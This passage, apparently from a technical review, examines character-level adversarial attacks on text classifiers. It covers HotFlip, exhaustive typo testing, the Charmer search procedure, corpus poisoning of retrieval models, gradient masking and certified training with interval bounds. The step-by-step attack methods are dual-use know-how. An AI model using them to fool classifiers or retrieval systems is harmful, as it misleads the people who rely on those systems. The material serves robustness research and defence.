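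The length of that list decides whether the test is possible. Huang and colleagues allowed one substitute per letter, a neighbour on the keyboard, so a variant depends only on which letters have typos. A text with $n$ such letters and a budget of $k$ typos has

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}$$

variants, including the original. The largest sets in their test data come from a film review with 205 changeable letters and a news item with 721:

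| Typos allowed | Largest set, film review | Largest set, news item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 206 | 722 |
| 2 | 21,116 | 260,282 |
| 3 | 1,436,026 | about 62 million |

The last figure is calculated from the formula, and Huang and colleagues didn't attempt that case. They stopped at three typos on reviews because a fourth would raise the maximum number of variants to about 73 million. Most texts have far fewer variants. The short review sentence described earlier has 2,951.

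The keyboard rule is the main reason the sets are small. Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025) instead allowed any insertion, deletion or replacement, and their largest sets for a single edit had 33,742 texts on reviews and 85,686 on news, more than a hundred times as many as under the keyboard rule. On one high-end graphics processor, exhaustive testing took 2 to 4 seconds per review and 15 to 29 seconds per news item. On a dataset of fake-news articles it took 16 to 20 minutes per text, so they tested only 50. With two edits, the test ran out of time on every dataset.

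### Keyboard typos in film reviews and news items

Huang and colleagues used two datasets, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and AG News. SST contains sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative, 67,349 for training and 1,821 for testing. Their small classifier slides 100 filters over the characters, averages each filter's output over the whole text, and passes the averages to one dense layer for reviews or a few for news.

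They trained this classifier in three ways. The first used only the original texts. The second added a random variant of each text, with typos in up to three letters. The third added the variant that HotFlip found against the current model, also with up to three typos. The original and the edited text each had half the weight in the loss. At test time, the attacker could make up to three typos in a review and two in a news item. The table gives accuracy in percent:

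| Training | Reviews, no typos | Reviews, HotFlip | Reviews, every edit | News, no typos | News, HotFlip | News, every edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| Random typos | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 | 88.4 | 77.5 | 72.0 |
| HotFlip typos | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |

On film reviews, the HotFlip-trained model remains vulnerable to typos, even though the HotFlip attack lowers its accuracy by only four points. Without typos, it classifies about 1,440 of the 1,821 test reviews correctly. About 1,360 of these survive HotFlip, but only 470 survive every edit. For nearly 900 reviews, then, some combination of three or fewer typos fools the model, but HotFlip doesn't find it. HotFlip fools the model on 5% of the reviews it had classified correctly, while trying every edit fools it on 67%.

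Huang and colleagues print a few of the missed typos. A model correctly rated "you 've seen them a million times ." as negative. HotFlip couldn't change the rating, but replacing "seen" with "sern" turned it positive. The sentence has 26 letters, so the keyboard rule allows only 26 variants with a single typo, and running the model on all of them would have found this one. In another review, "choose your reaction" became "choose tour reaction" and the rating went from positive to negative. The vocabulary rule of Ebrahimi and colleagues would have excluded that edit because "tour" is a real word, even though the edit doesn't change what the review says about the film.

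An exhaustive accuracy of 25.8% is also low in absolute terms. Abad Rocamora and colleagues put the accuracy of a classifier that always gives the more common label at 55.7% on their sample of SST reviews, and no typo could change its answers. Because such a classifier would be useless, exhaustive accuracy has to be read together with accuracy on clean texts.

On news, HotFlip gave a much better estimate of worst-case accuracy. The adversarially trained model scored 85.5% under HotFlip and 81.6% when every edit was tried. Trying every edit caused errors on 10% of the items it classified correctly without typos, compared with 27% for the ordinary model.

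The 81.6% looks hard to reconcile with the 28.3% accuracy under attack that Ebrahimi and colleagues reported on the same dataset after HotFlip training. The networks differ, but most of the discrepancy probably comes from the attackers. Huang and colleagues' result is firm, but it applies to a weak attacker that could replace only two characters, each with a neighbouring key. Ebrahimi and colleagues' attacker could change up to 10% of the characters, each to almost anything.

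### Why the gap is wide on reviews and narrow on news

Part of the difference exists before any adversarial training. Huang and colleagues' ordinary models had an exhaustive accuracy of 10.3% on reviews and 65.1% on news, so the news model was already much harder to fool with the allowed typos. Several explanations seem plausible, and the experiments test only some of them.

The news attacker had a smaller budget relative to the length of the text. An average SST review has about 106 characters, judging by the number of edit positions that Abad Rocamora and colleagues counted in 2024, and an average AG News item has roughly 240. Three typos in a review is therefore 2.8 per 100 characters, while two in a news item is 0.8. Abad Rocamora and colleagues gave their own attacker twice as many edits on news as on reviews because the texts are longer. Huang and colleagues had to allow fewer on news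 because the exhaustive test was too slow with three typos. Nobody can tell from these results how much of the difference between the datasets the smaller budget explains.

Huang and colleagues' network also dilutes each typo by averaging each filter's outputs. On reviews, the filters are five characters wide, so a typo changes at most five of the roughly 100 outputs per filter, and three typos change at most 15, or about 15%. On news, the filters are ten characters wide, so two typos change at most 20 of about 230 outputs, or about 9%. These limits are calculated only from the network's design, and a few changed outputs can still matter a lot if they are large.

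Abad Rocamora and colleagues did test the effect of length in 2025, within each dataset. They tried every single-character edit and compared the texts that passed with those that failed:

| Dataset | Average length of safe texts | Average length of texts that failed |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 109.5 characters | 93.2 characters |
| AG News | 248.4 characters | 221.4 characters |

Longer texts were safer in both, even though they give the attacker more edits to choose from. Abad Rocamora and colleagues think a single changed character probably alters the meaning of a long text less. But the failures include texts the model got wrong before any edit, so short texts may simply be harder to classify. The researchers also trained these models with a method that limits how much any edit can change the output, so the finding may not carry over exactly to HotFlip-trained models. It also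 covers only how often texts fail, not how many of the failures HotFlip misses.

The most direct evidence concerns the size of the perturbation set. Huang and colleagues also trained word-level models on the same film reviews and let the attacker replace up to three words with synonyms. The largest set had 5,136 texts, compared with 1,436,026 for character typos. After HotFlip training, the word-level model scored 76.8% under HotFlip and 74.6% when every edit was tried, a gap of 2.2 points, compared with 49.1 points for the character-level model. Huang and colleagues conclude that larger sets widen the gap. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of set size, though, because the word-level model also used pretrained word vectors, and a synonym's vector is often close to that of the original word.

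Pruthi and colleagues provide further evidence that the number of options matters, with the model and the reviews held fixed. They tried every allowed one-character edit on a character-level sentiment classifier that scored 70.3% on clean text. The edits could affect only the inner letters of words with at least four letters, excluding common function words.

| Edits the attacker may make | Accuracy when every such edit is tried |
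|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 53.6% |
| Delete a letter | 48.8% |
| Slip to a neighbouring key | 40.8% |
| Insert a letter | 33.8% |
| Any of the above | 32.6% |

Swaps and deletions allow only one edit per position, and they did the least damage. Insertions allow any character in the alphabet at each position and did almost as much damage as all four edit types combined. A word-level classifier that scored 79.2% on clean text still scored 58.6% under all four types, because it gives most misspellings the same "unknown" vector.

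Huang and colleagues' largest set was more than five times as large for reviews, with three typos, as for news, with two. This gap in set size may explain part of the difference between the two datasets.

Redundancy is another possible explanation, but none of these experiments tested it. A news item usually contains several words that indicate its topic, such as the names of a company, its executives and a stock exchange, and two typos can't obscure them all. The sentiment of a one-sentence review, by contrast, may depend on a single adjective. This fits the finding on length, since longer texts tend to contain more clues, but a proper test would compare texts of equal length with different numbers of clues.

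The gap also depends on how the attacker searches. In 2025, Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared exhaustive testing of single edits with an attack that measures the true loss of many candidate edits. Their most accurate AG News model had 62.20% accuracy under the attack and 62.07% when every edit was tried. On SST-2, accuracy was 48.81% and 48.78%. So a search can find the worst edits even in short reviews. HotFlip misses many of them because it relies on the gradient's estimate instead of measuring the true loss.

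### How much robustness the training adds

Subtracting the ordinary model's accuracy from that of each trained model gives the gain from training. For Huang and colleagues' models, in percentage points:

| Dataset and training | Gain measured with HotFlip | Gain measured with every edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, HotFlip typos | 38.4 | 15.5 |
| Reviews, random typos | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| News, HotFlip typos | 10.1 | 16.5 |
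| News, random typos | 2.1 | 6.9 |

On reviews, training on HotFlip's typos made the model more robust, but only by about two-fifths as much as testing with HotFlip indicates. Most of the apparent improvement comes from reviews on which the model now withstands the edits HotFlip selects but still fails on other edits. This is to be expected when the same attack supplies both the training examples and the test.

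On news, by contrast, HotFlip underestimates the gain, measuring 10.1 points when the real gain is 16.5. The training removed many weaknesses that HotFlip had missed in the ordinary news model, whose two scores differ by 10.3 points because of those missed weaknesses. A gain measured with HotFlip can therefore be too large or too small.

Training on more typos than the test allowed may have helped the news model. Huang and colleagues trained both models on up to three typos, then tested the news model on fewer and the review model on up to three. Training on three or more typos might therefore help a model expected to face two, though these experiments don't isolate that effect.

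Training on random typos also looks more effective under exhaustive testing. On news, it achieved about two-fifths of the gain from HotFlip training (6.9 points against 16.5), compared with only a fifth by HotFlip's own measure. It lowered clean accuracy by about a point, while HotFlip training raised it slightly. On reviews, random typos added little by either measure. HotFlip training worked better on both news and reviews, which supports using the gradient to pick training examples even when it misses many of the worst ones.

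Training on misspellings doesn't always produce a real gain. Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT, a subword model, on film reviews with one-character edits that had fooled the current model, adding new ones as the model changed. They picked these edits at random from the successful ones, without HotFlip. This training raised accuracy only from 45.8% to 47.0% when they tried every allowed one-character edit, and lowered it from 24.6% to 20.2% against two edits. The two-edit figures come from a greedy search, which keeps the most damaging first edit and then tries every second one, so the true accuracies may be lower. They observed that the trained models had low error on the training data but didn't cope with misspellings of new words at test time.

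Exhaustive testing can be unfair to a model because it counts every changed answer as a failure, even when the typo changes the meaning and the new answer is reasonable. Pruthi and colleagues checked this with 50 reviews that their attacks had caused a model to misclassify. Readers judged that 48 of them kept their original sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews. The problem therefore seems small with one or two edits to the inside of longer words. Three typos anywhere in a short sentence could change the meaning more often, so some of the failures among Huang and colleagues' reviews may not be real mistakes. Such cases would have to be very common to account for a gap of 49 points.

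These results don't show how the original HotFlip experiment would have turned out if every edit had been tried. With nine flips, a 98-character news item has more than $10^{28}$ variants, so nobody can check how many of the roughly 2,150 items that survived Ebrahimi and colleagues' beam search are safe against all of them.

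## Why the gradient misses the worst edits

After Huang and colleagues trained a review classifier with HotFlip, some combination of up to three typos could still fool it on nearly 900 test reviews where HotFlip had failed. Any attack can miss harmful edits because it returns only one edited text, and another might fool the model when that one doesn't. HotFlip has the further problem that it ranks edits by a first-order estimate, which often places harmful edits below harmless ones.

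### An attack gives a lower bound on the worst loss

Write $\hat{x}$ for the text that an attack returns. As long as the attacker stays within the perturbation set, the worst text in the set has at least as high a loss:

$$J(\theta, \hat{x}, y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}(x)} J(\theta, x', y)$$

The loss under attack equals the worst loss only if the attack finds a worst text. Otherwise it is lower, and for the same reason accuracy under attack can't be lower than exhaustive accuracy. None of this depends on gradients, so it would also hold for random typos, or for an attacker who measured the true loss of a million variants.

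The inequality doesn't limit how large the gap can be. In the toy text from earlier, the worst version has a loss of 2.5. An attack that returns the version with a loss of 0.3 gives a lower bound that is correct but nearly useless.

The inequality holds only for the model's actual loss on $\hat{x}$. The gradient's estimate of that loss can be too high, as it was for "tqam" in the "team wins" example, or too low, as it was for "teaw".

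A loose bound makes a tester too confident. It can do more harm in adversarial training, which lowers the loss on the gradient-selected flips (the left side of the inequality) without necessarily lowering the worst-case loss (the right side).

### A flip is a jump between letters

The slopes describe what happens to the loss when the input changes a little, but a flip replaces the whole letter. Suppose that the loss depends on one number, $u$, which is the embedding of a single letter, and that $J(u) = u^2 - u$. The present letter has $u = 0$, where the slope $2u - 1$ is −1. The attacker can replace it with a letter at $u = 3$ or one at $u = -1$:

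| New letter | Estimated rise in loss ($-1 \times u$) | True rise in loss ($u^2 - u$) |
|---|---|---|
| $u = 3$ | −3 | 6 |
| $u = -1$ | 1 | 2 |

HotFlip picks the letter at −1 and gains 2, but the other letter would have gained 6. The estimate for the better flip has the wrong sign, so an attacker who considers only flips with positive scores would never try it.

For small steps, the slope is right. Moving $u$ from 0 to 0.1 does lower the loss, by 0.09. But the curve turns upward at 0.5, and there is no letter at 0.1. The error of the estimate here is exactly $u^2$, which is 9 for the far letter and 1 for the near one. More generally, the change in loss for a flip vector $\vec{v}$ is

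$$J(x+\vec{v}) - J(x) = \nabla_x J^T \vec{v} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\vec{v}^T H\, \vec{v} + \dots$$

where $H$ holds the second derivatives, which measure how fast the slopes themselves change. HotFlip keeps only the first term. A flip vector always has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the attacker can't shrink the later terms by taking a smaller step.

Kinks in some networks can also hide a flip from the gradient completely. The classifier that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked keeps only the largest output of each filter in a word. Suppose a filter of width three gives 0.6 for "moo" and 0.2 for "ood", so the feature for "mood" is 0.6. The gradient flows back only through "moo", so this filter contributes nothing to the slopes at the fourth letter. If the filter gives 0.9 for "ooP", the flip to "mooP" raises the feature by half, but the filter's gradient doesn't show it. Other filters may still reveal the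 flip, but a filter that responds only to the new string can't.

Misranking a single flip is enough to explain some of the edits that HotFlip missed, such as the change from "seen" to "sern".

In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) attribute errors of this kind to the distance between the current token's embedding and its replacement's. They searched for glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that a language model can't repeat on request. Their search uses the same first-order estimate to find tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible. At each step, it considers only the 32 tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the current token's. Without this restriction, the search found far fewer glitch tokens, and larger neighbourhoods generally did worse than small ones.

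The result fits the argument about distance, but it has another possible explanation. Glitch tokens tend to cluster in the embedding space, as Wu and colleagues mention, so the neighbours of one glitch token would be good candidates even if the estimate were equally accurate everywhere. In any case, staying close doesn't help find the worst misspelling when the worst letter is far away, as in the example above.

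### Flips that work only together

Let $x_1$ be 0 before a certain flip and 1 after it, let $x_2$ do the same for a flip elsewhere in the text, and let the loss be

$$\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$$

With neither flip, the expression inside the maximum is −1.5, so the loss is 0. With one flip, the expression is −0.5 and the loss is still 0. With both flips, the expression and the loss are 0.5. A classifier could behave like this if a news item names the same company twice. If the attacker misspells only one name, the classifier can still identify the topic from the other, so the attacker has to misspell both.

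The gradient at the original text is zero in the directions of both flips, so HotFlip scores them the same as flips that do nothing. Recomputing the gradient after the first flip doesn't help, because the loss is still flat there.

An attacker who measures true losses does a little better. No single flip raises the loss, so the first choice depends on luck. But once one of the two flips is in place, the attacker can try the other and see the loss rise to 0.5, even though its gradient score is still zero. To be sure of finding such a pair, the attacker has to try pairs, and even a short news item has millions.

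Interactions can also make flips redundant, as in "tqaw", where the second flip added almost nothing. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore remeasure the importance of every position after each edit.

### One gradient for the whole budget

One-shot search, the inner adversary for both the news classifier and the translation models, ignores interactions between flips, so even perfect estimates for the individual flips could add up to the wrong total.

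The closest parallel on images is an attack that may change only a few pixels, but by any amount, so the attacker has to choose positions, as on text. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained classifiers of small photographs against such attacks and tested them with a strong combination of attacks that could change 20 pixels. A model trained on 20-step attacks classified 36.2% of the attacked images correctly, and a model trained on one-step attacks classified none correctly. With a different training loss, these rates rose to 61.7% and 31.0%.

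Zhong and colleagues trace the collapse to the choice of pixels. When they applied the one-step attack's changes at fractions of full strength, the one-step model's accuracy stayed at or above 69% at every strength they tried, so its weaknesses had to be at other pixels. They also let the training attack change more pixels than the test attack, much as Ebrahimi and colleagues trained with flips to 20% of the characters and tested with flips to 10%. With six times as many pixels, accuracy on clean images fell from 77.5% to 32.5%, and accuracy under the strong attack stayed at zero.

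Character-level classifiers haven't shown a collapse like this. One-shot training still gave the news classifier some protection against beam search, and exhaustive testing showed a real gain on both of Huang and colleagues' datasets. The tasks and networks differ too much to say why the text classifiers did better.

Zhong and colleagues also explain why training on a few large changes is unstable. A small update to the parameters can move the worst perturbation to entirely different pixels, which makes the training signal jump. The possible jump grows with the distance between the old perturbation and the new one. Character flips should cause similar instability, since two flips at different positions are always a distance of 2 apart in the one-hot grid, even when a tiny update caused the switch from one to the other.

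### Edits that the inner adversary never tries

An attack can also miss the worst edit because that edit was never a candidate, and better estimates wouldn't help. If the trainer searches a smaller set $\mathcal{S}_{\text{train}}$ inside the attacker's set $\mathcal{S}$, then

$$\max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{train}}(x)} J(\theta, x', y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}(x)} J(\theta, x', y)$$

even when the trainer solves the smaller problem perfectly. The news classifier, for example, never trained on insertions or deletions, and the gradient-trained translation models never trained on shuffled words.

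Training a model against one kind of edit may not protect it against another. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on film reviews against an attack that replaces whole tokens. Before this training, a single character edit fooled the model on 64.0% of the reviews it had classified correctly. Afterwards, the average was 67.3% across five training runs, whose results varied by several points.

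They also show that a defence can look much stronger than it is when tested against a narrow set of edits. One defence replaces each word with a code shared by similar strings, so most typos leave the code unchanged. An attacker who had to leave the first and last letters of each word alone, and obey three other rules, broke it on 0.96% of texts. Dropping one of these rules, which allowed changes only to lowercase English letters, raised the success rate to 98.09%.

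### How often the ranking is wrong

In 2018, Ebrahimi and colleagues tested how well estimated rises in loss matched true ones on their German-to-English translation model. They applied the highest-scoring flip to every word of each test sentence, added up the scores, and compared the total with the true rise in the sentence's loss. The rank correlation was 0.61.

This figure compares different sentences, whereas an attacker chooses between edits to the same sentence. A long sentence receives more flips and has more output words to get wrong, which raises both the estimate and the true loss. Sentence length could therefore explain some of the correlation, even if the estimate were bad at judging which letter to substitute. However, applying all the flips at once adds interactions between them, which probably lowers the correlation.

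The estimates also varied less than the true rises in loss, which Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute to the linear approximation. If every estimate were too small by the same factor, the best single flip would still rank first. But their beam search adds the estimated rise from the next flip to the true loss of the current text, so estimates that are too small make it favour texts whose loss is already high over texts with a strong next flip.

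Ebrahimi's timing test measures this more directly for characters. By its figures, the gradient-based attacker missed about four in ten of the texts that one flip could break.

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compares the gradient's ranking of token replacements with the true ranking, in models that search a collection of documents. The gradient's top choice was the best replacement 9% of the time and one of the ten best 58% of the time. With the paper's example vocabulary of 32,500 tokens, a random choice would be among the ten best about 0.03% of the time. The gradient therefore does far better than chance but still usually misses the best replacement. These figures are for tokens, and a letter has only about 70 possible replacements, so the percentages for character flips could be quite different.

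In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) searched for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They sampled replacement tokens from the 1,024 with the best gradient scores and recorded which ones improved the prompt. Tokens near the bottom of this list improved it almost as often as tokens near the top, but the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain.

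Cardoso and colleagues then drew candidates from the language model's own predictions instead of the gradient. Many of the replacements that helped had middling gradient scores, and some scored among the worst. The worst-scoring ones were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, so the estimate seems to undervalue certain tokens systematically. Nobody has shown that the same happens with punctuation marks in character-level classifiers, though it would be easy to check.

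### Training may make the gradient misleading

All these measurements come from models without adversarial training. The training might make the estimate worse. In HotFlip training, the parameters $\theta$ appear twice in the objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[J(\theta, \hat{x}_{\theta}, y)\big]$$

Here $\hat{x}_{\theta}$ is the text that HotFlip returns when it uses the gradient of the model with parameters $\theta$. A model can reach a low training loss either by classifying every permitted text correctly or by having gradients that lead HotFlip to harmless flips. Each update treats the chosen flips as fixed, so it doesn't directly optimize for misleading gradients. But if the model ends up with them, its training loss is low, so further training does little to correct them.

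Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, made this argument for image classifiers and found evidence for it. They compared a standard network, Inception v3, with a version trained on one-step attacks:

| Measurement | Standard network | After one-step training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from the one-step attack relative to an iterative attack | 19% | 7% |
| Similarity of the two attacks' directions (1 = identical) | 0.13 | 0.02 |
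| Average size of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The one-step attack had become much worse at finding the highest loss. The gradient had grown, so this wasn't because the loss had become flat around each image.

The trained network also made more errors on changes computed on a different, undefended network (36.3%) than on one-step changes computed from its own gradient (26.6%). An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so a result like this points to gradient masking. Changes computed on the trained network also did less damage to undefended networks than changes computed on a standard one, which shows that training had weakened the attack itself, not just made the network more resistant.

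Later studies on images suggest further ways to detect masking. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) tracks the losses from one-step and iterative attacks during training. The two losses start out close together and drift apart when the model trains on one-step attacks, but stay close when it trains on iterative ones. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes measuring the error of the linear approximation before and after a defence. A larger error can stop one-step attacks without making the model more robust. *SORA* (2026) describes extreme cases, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting, where accuracy under iterative attacks falls to 0% within a few epochs while accuracy under one-step attacks rises sharply.

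Gradients in text models can be misleading. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) deliberately built a model with this flaw. They trained a small network whose predictions were uninformative but whose gradients were large on unimportant words, then merged it with a BERT classifier. In one version, the small network drew the gradient to the first word of the sentence. HotFlip had needed one replacement to fool the original model on 31.7% of film reviews. On the merged model, it needed two replacements for 31.4% of them, because the first was wasted. In another version, HotFlip first replaced words like "the" and "of". The merged model looked harder to attack, even though it gave the same answer as the original on 99% of reviews.

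Nobody manipulated the gradients of the character-level classifiers, so the question is whether HotFlip training had a similar effect by accident. On film reviews, it raised accuracy under HotFlip by 38 points and exhaustive accuracy by only 15.5. Huang and colleagues' figures also show how good HotFlip was at finding weaknesses before and after training. The table counts texts that a model classified correctly without typos, as a percentage of the test set:

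| Dataset and training | Some allowed edit breaks the text | HotFlip breaks the text | Share of breakable texts that HotFlip found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, ordinary | 69.5 | 43.3 | 62% |
| Reviews, random typos | 66.1 | 42.0 | 64% |
| Reviews, HotFlip typos | 53.2 | 4.1 | 8% |
| News, ordinary | 24.4 | 14.1 | 58% |
| News, random typos | 16.4 | 10.9 | 66% |
| News, HotFlip typos | 8.9 | 5.0 | 56% |

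On news, HotFlip found a little over half of the breakable items both before and after the model trained on HotFlip's typos. On reviews, the share it found fell from 62% to 8% after this training, and training on random typos had no such effect. The number of reviews with a weakness that HotFlip misses rose from about 480 to about 890.

Masking would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. HotFlip training may have removed the harmful typos that the gradient ranks highly and left those it had always ranked too low, like the letter at $u = 3$. The estimate for any particular typo would then be no worse than before. Harmful typos may also have become rarer. If a third of a review's variants fool the model, even a poor ranking will find one of them, but if only one in a thousand does, the ranking has to be good. The model would then have improved, but exhaustive accuracy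 wouldn't show it, because a review counts as lost if even one variant fools the model.

Tramèr and colleagues' transfer test could help separate these explanations. It would apply the typos that HotFlip chooses on the trained model to the ordinary one. If they do much less damage there than typos chosen on the ordinary model, the gradient has become a worse guide. The error of the linear approximation would also be easy to measure, because the keyboard rule allows at most 205 single typos in any of the reviews. Huang and colleagues compared accuracies, not gradients, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

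### What the estimate is still good for

Ebrahimi and colleagues defend the estimate as a way to rank edits, so its size doesn't matter as long as the order is roughly right. An attacker needs one edit that fools the model, not the worst one, and an undefended classifier usually has many. HotFlip could therefore succeed on 98% of news items with an estimate that is often wrong about the best flip.

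Running the model on a shortlist of the highest-scoring flips corrects many of the remaining errors. HotFlip+ does this, which is why it needed fewer flips than ordinary HotFlip on toxic comments. In the example with $u^2 - u$, running the model on both letters reveals the gain of 6.

Su and colleagues found that the composition of the list matters. The usual attack on document search takes the 150 best-scoring tokens for one random position. Su and colleagues instead took the five best for each of 30 positions, which requires the same number of forward passes. Against one search model, this raised the attack's success rate by 15 points on one set of questions and 17 on another. This fits Cardoso and colleagues' observation that the largest gains cluster at the top of the ranking.

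Checking helps only with edits that are on the list. A flip with a strongly negative score, like the one to $u = 3$, falls off the list once enough other flips score higher. Two flips that work only together each score zero, and an insertion never appears on the list if the attacker scores only flips.

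## Replacing the gradient with stronger search or with proofs

Choosing edits by the loss they cause, rather than by the gradient, can catch edits that a gradient-based shortlist misses, but it takes hundreds of times more computation. Another approach is to compute an upper bound on the worst loss instead of searching for the worst edit. If the bound is low enough, it proves that no allowed edit can change the classifier's prediction for that text. Researchers trained classifiers in both ways between 2019 and 2025.

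### Choosing edits by their true loss

Charmer, an attack that Abad Rocamora and colleagues published in 2024, only ever runs the model forward. It treats a text as a row of slots, with an empty slot before, between and after the letters, so "Hello" becomes "_H_e_l_l_o_" and a text of $L$ characters has $2L+1$ slots. Filling an empty slot is an insertion, emptying a full one is a deletion, and changing a slot's letter is a replacement. Each round works like this:

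1. Put a space into each slot in turn, run the model on the resulting text and record the loss. (If the slot already holds a space, empty it.)
2. Keep the 20 slots with the highest losses.
3. Try every character of the alphabet in each of these slots, and also an empty slot, and keep the text with the highest loss.
4. Stop if the label has changed or the budget is used up. Otherwise, start again from the new text.

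The average review in SST-2, a version of the film-review dataset, has 214 slots, and the alphabet has 55 characters. A round therefore takes 214 + 20 × 56 = 1,334 forward passes, compared with about 12,000 for trying every character in every slot. Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose 20 slots because checking more hardly raised the success rate. Picking 20 slots at random worked much worse.

This search tries every letter in the chosen slots, so it finds flips that the gradient rates badly because the new letter's embedding is far away. It can still miss a slot where a space does no harm but one particular letter would. It also makes one edit at a time, so it can miss two edits that work only together. For single edits, these weaknesses seem to matter little, because on the convolutional classifiers of 2025 Charmer did almost as much damage as trying every edit.

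With a budget of ten edits, Charmer fooled an ordinary BERT on every SST-2 review that BERT had classified correctly, using 1.47 edits on average. Across the datasets, its most common edits inserted punctuation marks, such as brackets and commas.

### Training BERT against Charmer

Abad Rocamora and colleagues then used Charmer as the inner adversary for BERT, with one edit per review. They trained with the TRADES objective, which adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for predictions that differ between the original and the edited text. The table also shows the BERT mentioned earlier that they trained against token replacements, using an attack called TextGrad. The figures for the two trained models are averages over five runs of one epoch each:

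| Training | Clean accuracy | Success of one character edit | Accuracy under that edit | Success of a word-replacement attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43% | 64.02% | 33.3% | 95.16% |
| Against Charmer | 87.20% | 20.34% | 69.5% | 95.17% |
| Against TextGrad | 80.94% | 67.34% | 26.4% | 71.36% |

Training against Charmer doubled accuracy under a single character edit but lowered clean accuracy by five points. It did not improve robustness to word replacements.

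Both training and the test attack allowed only one edit. One edit is much easier to withstand than the ten with which Charmer fooled the ordinary BERT every time, so the 20.34% can't be assumed to hold against an attacker with a larger budget. The model was also tested against the same attack it was trained on. That would normally be a serious weakness, but it matters less here if Charmer finds nearly all harmful single edits on BERT, as it did on the smaller classifiers.

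The budget is probably small because the attack takes so much computation. If all 67,349 SST-2 training texts were as long as the average test review, attacking each once with a single edit would take about 90 million forward passes. One-shot HotFlip would need 67,349 forward passes and as many backward passes.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried to bring the gradient back. Let $E^{(i)}$ be the embeddings of candidate text $i$, after the tokeniser has processed it. Instead of choosing one candidate, their gradient version blends them all with weights $u_i$ and looks for the most harmful blend:

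$$\max_{u}\; J\Big(\sum_i u_i E^{(i)},\, y\Big), \qquad u_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i u_i = 1$$

The weights can change gradually, so the attacker can follow the gradient in small steps and then choose the candidate with the largest weight. One candidate can have all the weight, so the highest loss over blends is at least as high as the highest loss over real texts. But a blend of several candidates is not a text, and the candidate with the largest weight may raise the loss only a little.

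The gradient version of Charmer was faster but less successful on all five datasets. On RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, it took about a quarter of the time, but its success rate was 72.64%, compared with 97.01% for the ordinary version. On news items it saved only 7% of the time and needed twice as many edits.

### Bounding every permitted edit at once

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst loss. Huang and colleagues trained on an upper bound, which encloses the worst loss from the other side:

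$$J(\theta, \hat{x}, y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}(x)} J(\theta, x', y) \;\le\; J_{\text{bound}}(\theta, x, y)$$

If training makes the right-hand side small, the worst loss must be small too, whichever edit causes it.

The simplest way to get an upper bound is to give each number in the embeddings a range that covers all permitted letters, then work out the range of every later number in the network. This allows far too much, because the ranges also cover texts in which every letter has changed at once. Huang and colleagues therefore start from a tighter shape. Let $x_0$ be the embeddings of the original text and $p^{(m)}$ those of the $m$-th text with a single typo. For a budget of $\delta$ typos, they take the original and the points

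$$z^{(m)} = x_0 + \delta\,(p^{(m)} - x_0)$$

as corners and fill in everything between them. The resulting shape is a simplex, the general form of a triangle. Each corner exaggerates one typo by a factor of $\delta$. With $\delta = 2$, a text with typos $a$ and $b$ lies halfway between two corners:

$$x_0 + (p^{(a)} - x_0) + (p^{(b)} - x_0) = \tfrac{1}{2} z^{(a)} + \tfrac{1}{2} z^{(b)}$$

The same averaging works for larger budgets, so the simplex contains every permitted text.

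Next, the method runs each corner through the network's first layer and records the smallest and largest value of each output. From there on it needs only these intervals. If a later layer computes $Wz + b$, the new limits are

$$l' = W^{+}l + W^{-}u + b, \qquad u' = W^{+}u + W^{-}l + b$$

where $l$ and $u$ are the old limits, and $W^{+}$ and $W^{-}$ hold the positive and negative weights. This is interval bound propagation. A text is proved safe if the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label. Verified accuracy is the share of test texts with such a proof. It can't exceed exhaustive accuracy.

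A safe text can fail to get a proof. Suppose a text has two letters, each with an embedding of 0 and one permitted substitute with an embedding of 1, and the budget is two typos. The corners are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The first layer computes $a = z_1 - z_2$ and $b = z_1 + z_2$:

| Corner | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | −2 | 2 |
| Interval | −2 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

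Suppose the correct label's lead over its rival is $1 - a + b$. This equals $1 + 2z_2$, which is never below 1, so the text is safe. But the intervals allow $a = 2$ with $b = 0$, which occurs at no corner, so they give a lower bound of −1 on the lead. If the lead were $3 - a + b$, the same calculation would give a lower bound of 1 and prove the text safe.

Errors like this add up from layer to layer. On an ordinary network, the intervals end up so wide that the method can verify few texts, so Huang and colleagues train the network to keep them narrow. Their loss is

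$$\kappa\, J(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\, J(\hat{z}, y)$$

where $z$ holds the scores on the original text, and $\hat{z}$ holds the worst scores that the intervals allow. The weight $\kappa$ starts at 1 and falls to 0.25, so the network learns the task before the bound dominates.

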